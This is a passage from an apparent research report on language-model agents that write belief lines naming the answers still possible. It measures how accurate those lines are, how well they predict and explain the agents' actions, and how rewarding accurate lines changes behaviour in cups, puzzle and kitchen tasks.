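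Training did not consistently make the stated beliefs more accurate. In the training games, the share of belief lines that named exactly the right set of answers rose from 48% to 60% for one model and fell by 3 and 6 percentage points for the other two. In the picture puzzles, the share fell for all three models. This is partly because trained agents reach later stages of a game, where there is more to keep track of. In situations that both the trained and untrained agents reached while several answers were still possible, the trained agents' belief lines were more often exactly right and less often settled on a single answer too early.

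Before training, a person who read the agent's belief that cups 2 and 4 were both possible would have expected it to lift another cup, and would often have been wrong. After training, that expectation would have been right about 98% of the time or more when the evidence was still insufficient. The agent's beliefs were readable in both cases, but a reader could reliably predict its actions from them only after it had learned to act on them. Training can therefore strengthen the link between belief and action without making the beliefs more accurate.

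Reminding the agent was much less effective. The test program rejected each agent's first answer and asked it to check its evidence. This made untrained models 6 to 11 points more accurate in the kitchens, but hardly helped elsewhere. In the cups task and related tasks, the models usually repeated their answer.

### How far the belief line explains the action

A line that names one answer is a less complete guide to what the agent does next than a line that names several. When a trained agent answered after a line naming one answer, it gave that answer at least 96% of the time. But in the cups task and related tasks, it answered immediately on only about 79% of the turns with such a line. On the others it took another step, most often to check the answer it had just named.

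This agreement between line and action also doesn't prove that the line causes the action. The agents receive the full transcript at every turn, so whatever leads an agent to write "cups 2 and 4" could also lead it to lift a cup, even if the words had no effect. An experimenter could test this by changing the line to "cup 4" before the agent chooses and checking whether it then names that cup.

An agent that acts on its belief can still fail if the belief is wrong. Untrained models mostly failed like the hasty agent in the Tiger problem, which opened a door when it should have kept listening, given its own belief. Trained models more often failed like the miscounting agent, whose action fitted a wrong belief. After training, models answered wrongly despite sufficient evidence in 10–15% of episodes, up from 2–4%. In at least 85% of these cases in the cups task and related tasks, the model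 had ruled out the true answer in its belief line. As with the miscounting agent, an engineer could find the mistake only by comparing the belief with what the agent had observed.

One possible way to prevent such mistakes is to reward accurate belief lines as well as actions. In a controlled comparison with one model, adding this reward raised the share of exact lines from 39% to 57% in the training games and from 60% to 82% in the picture puzzles, so a person could learn more from them. The agent also followed its line more closely. When the line named one answer, the agent answered at once on at least 95% of turns in the training games, even where the evidence still allowed several answers. In that situation, the agent without the extra reward answered only 44% of the time. Accuracy stayed about the same in the training games but fell on the unfamiliar tasks, slightly in the puzzles and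 from 55.5% to 45.8% in the kitchens.
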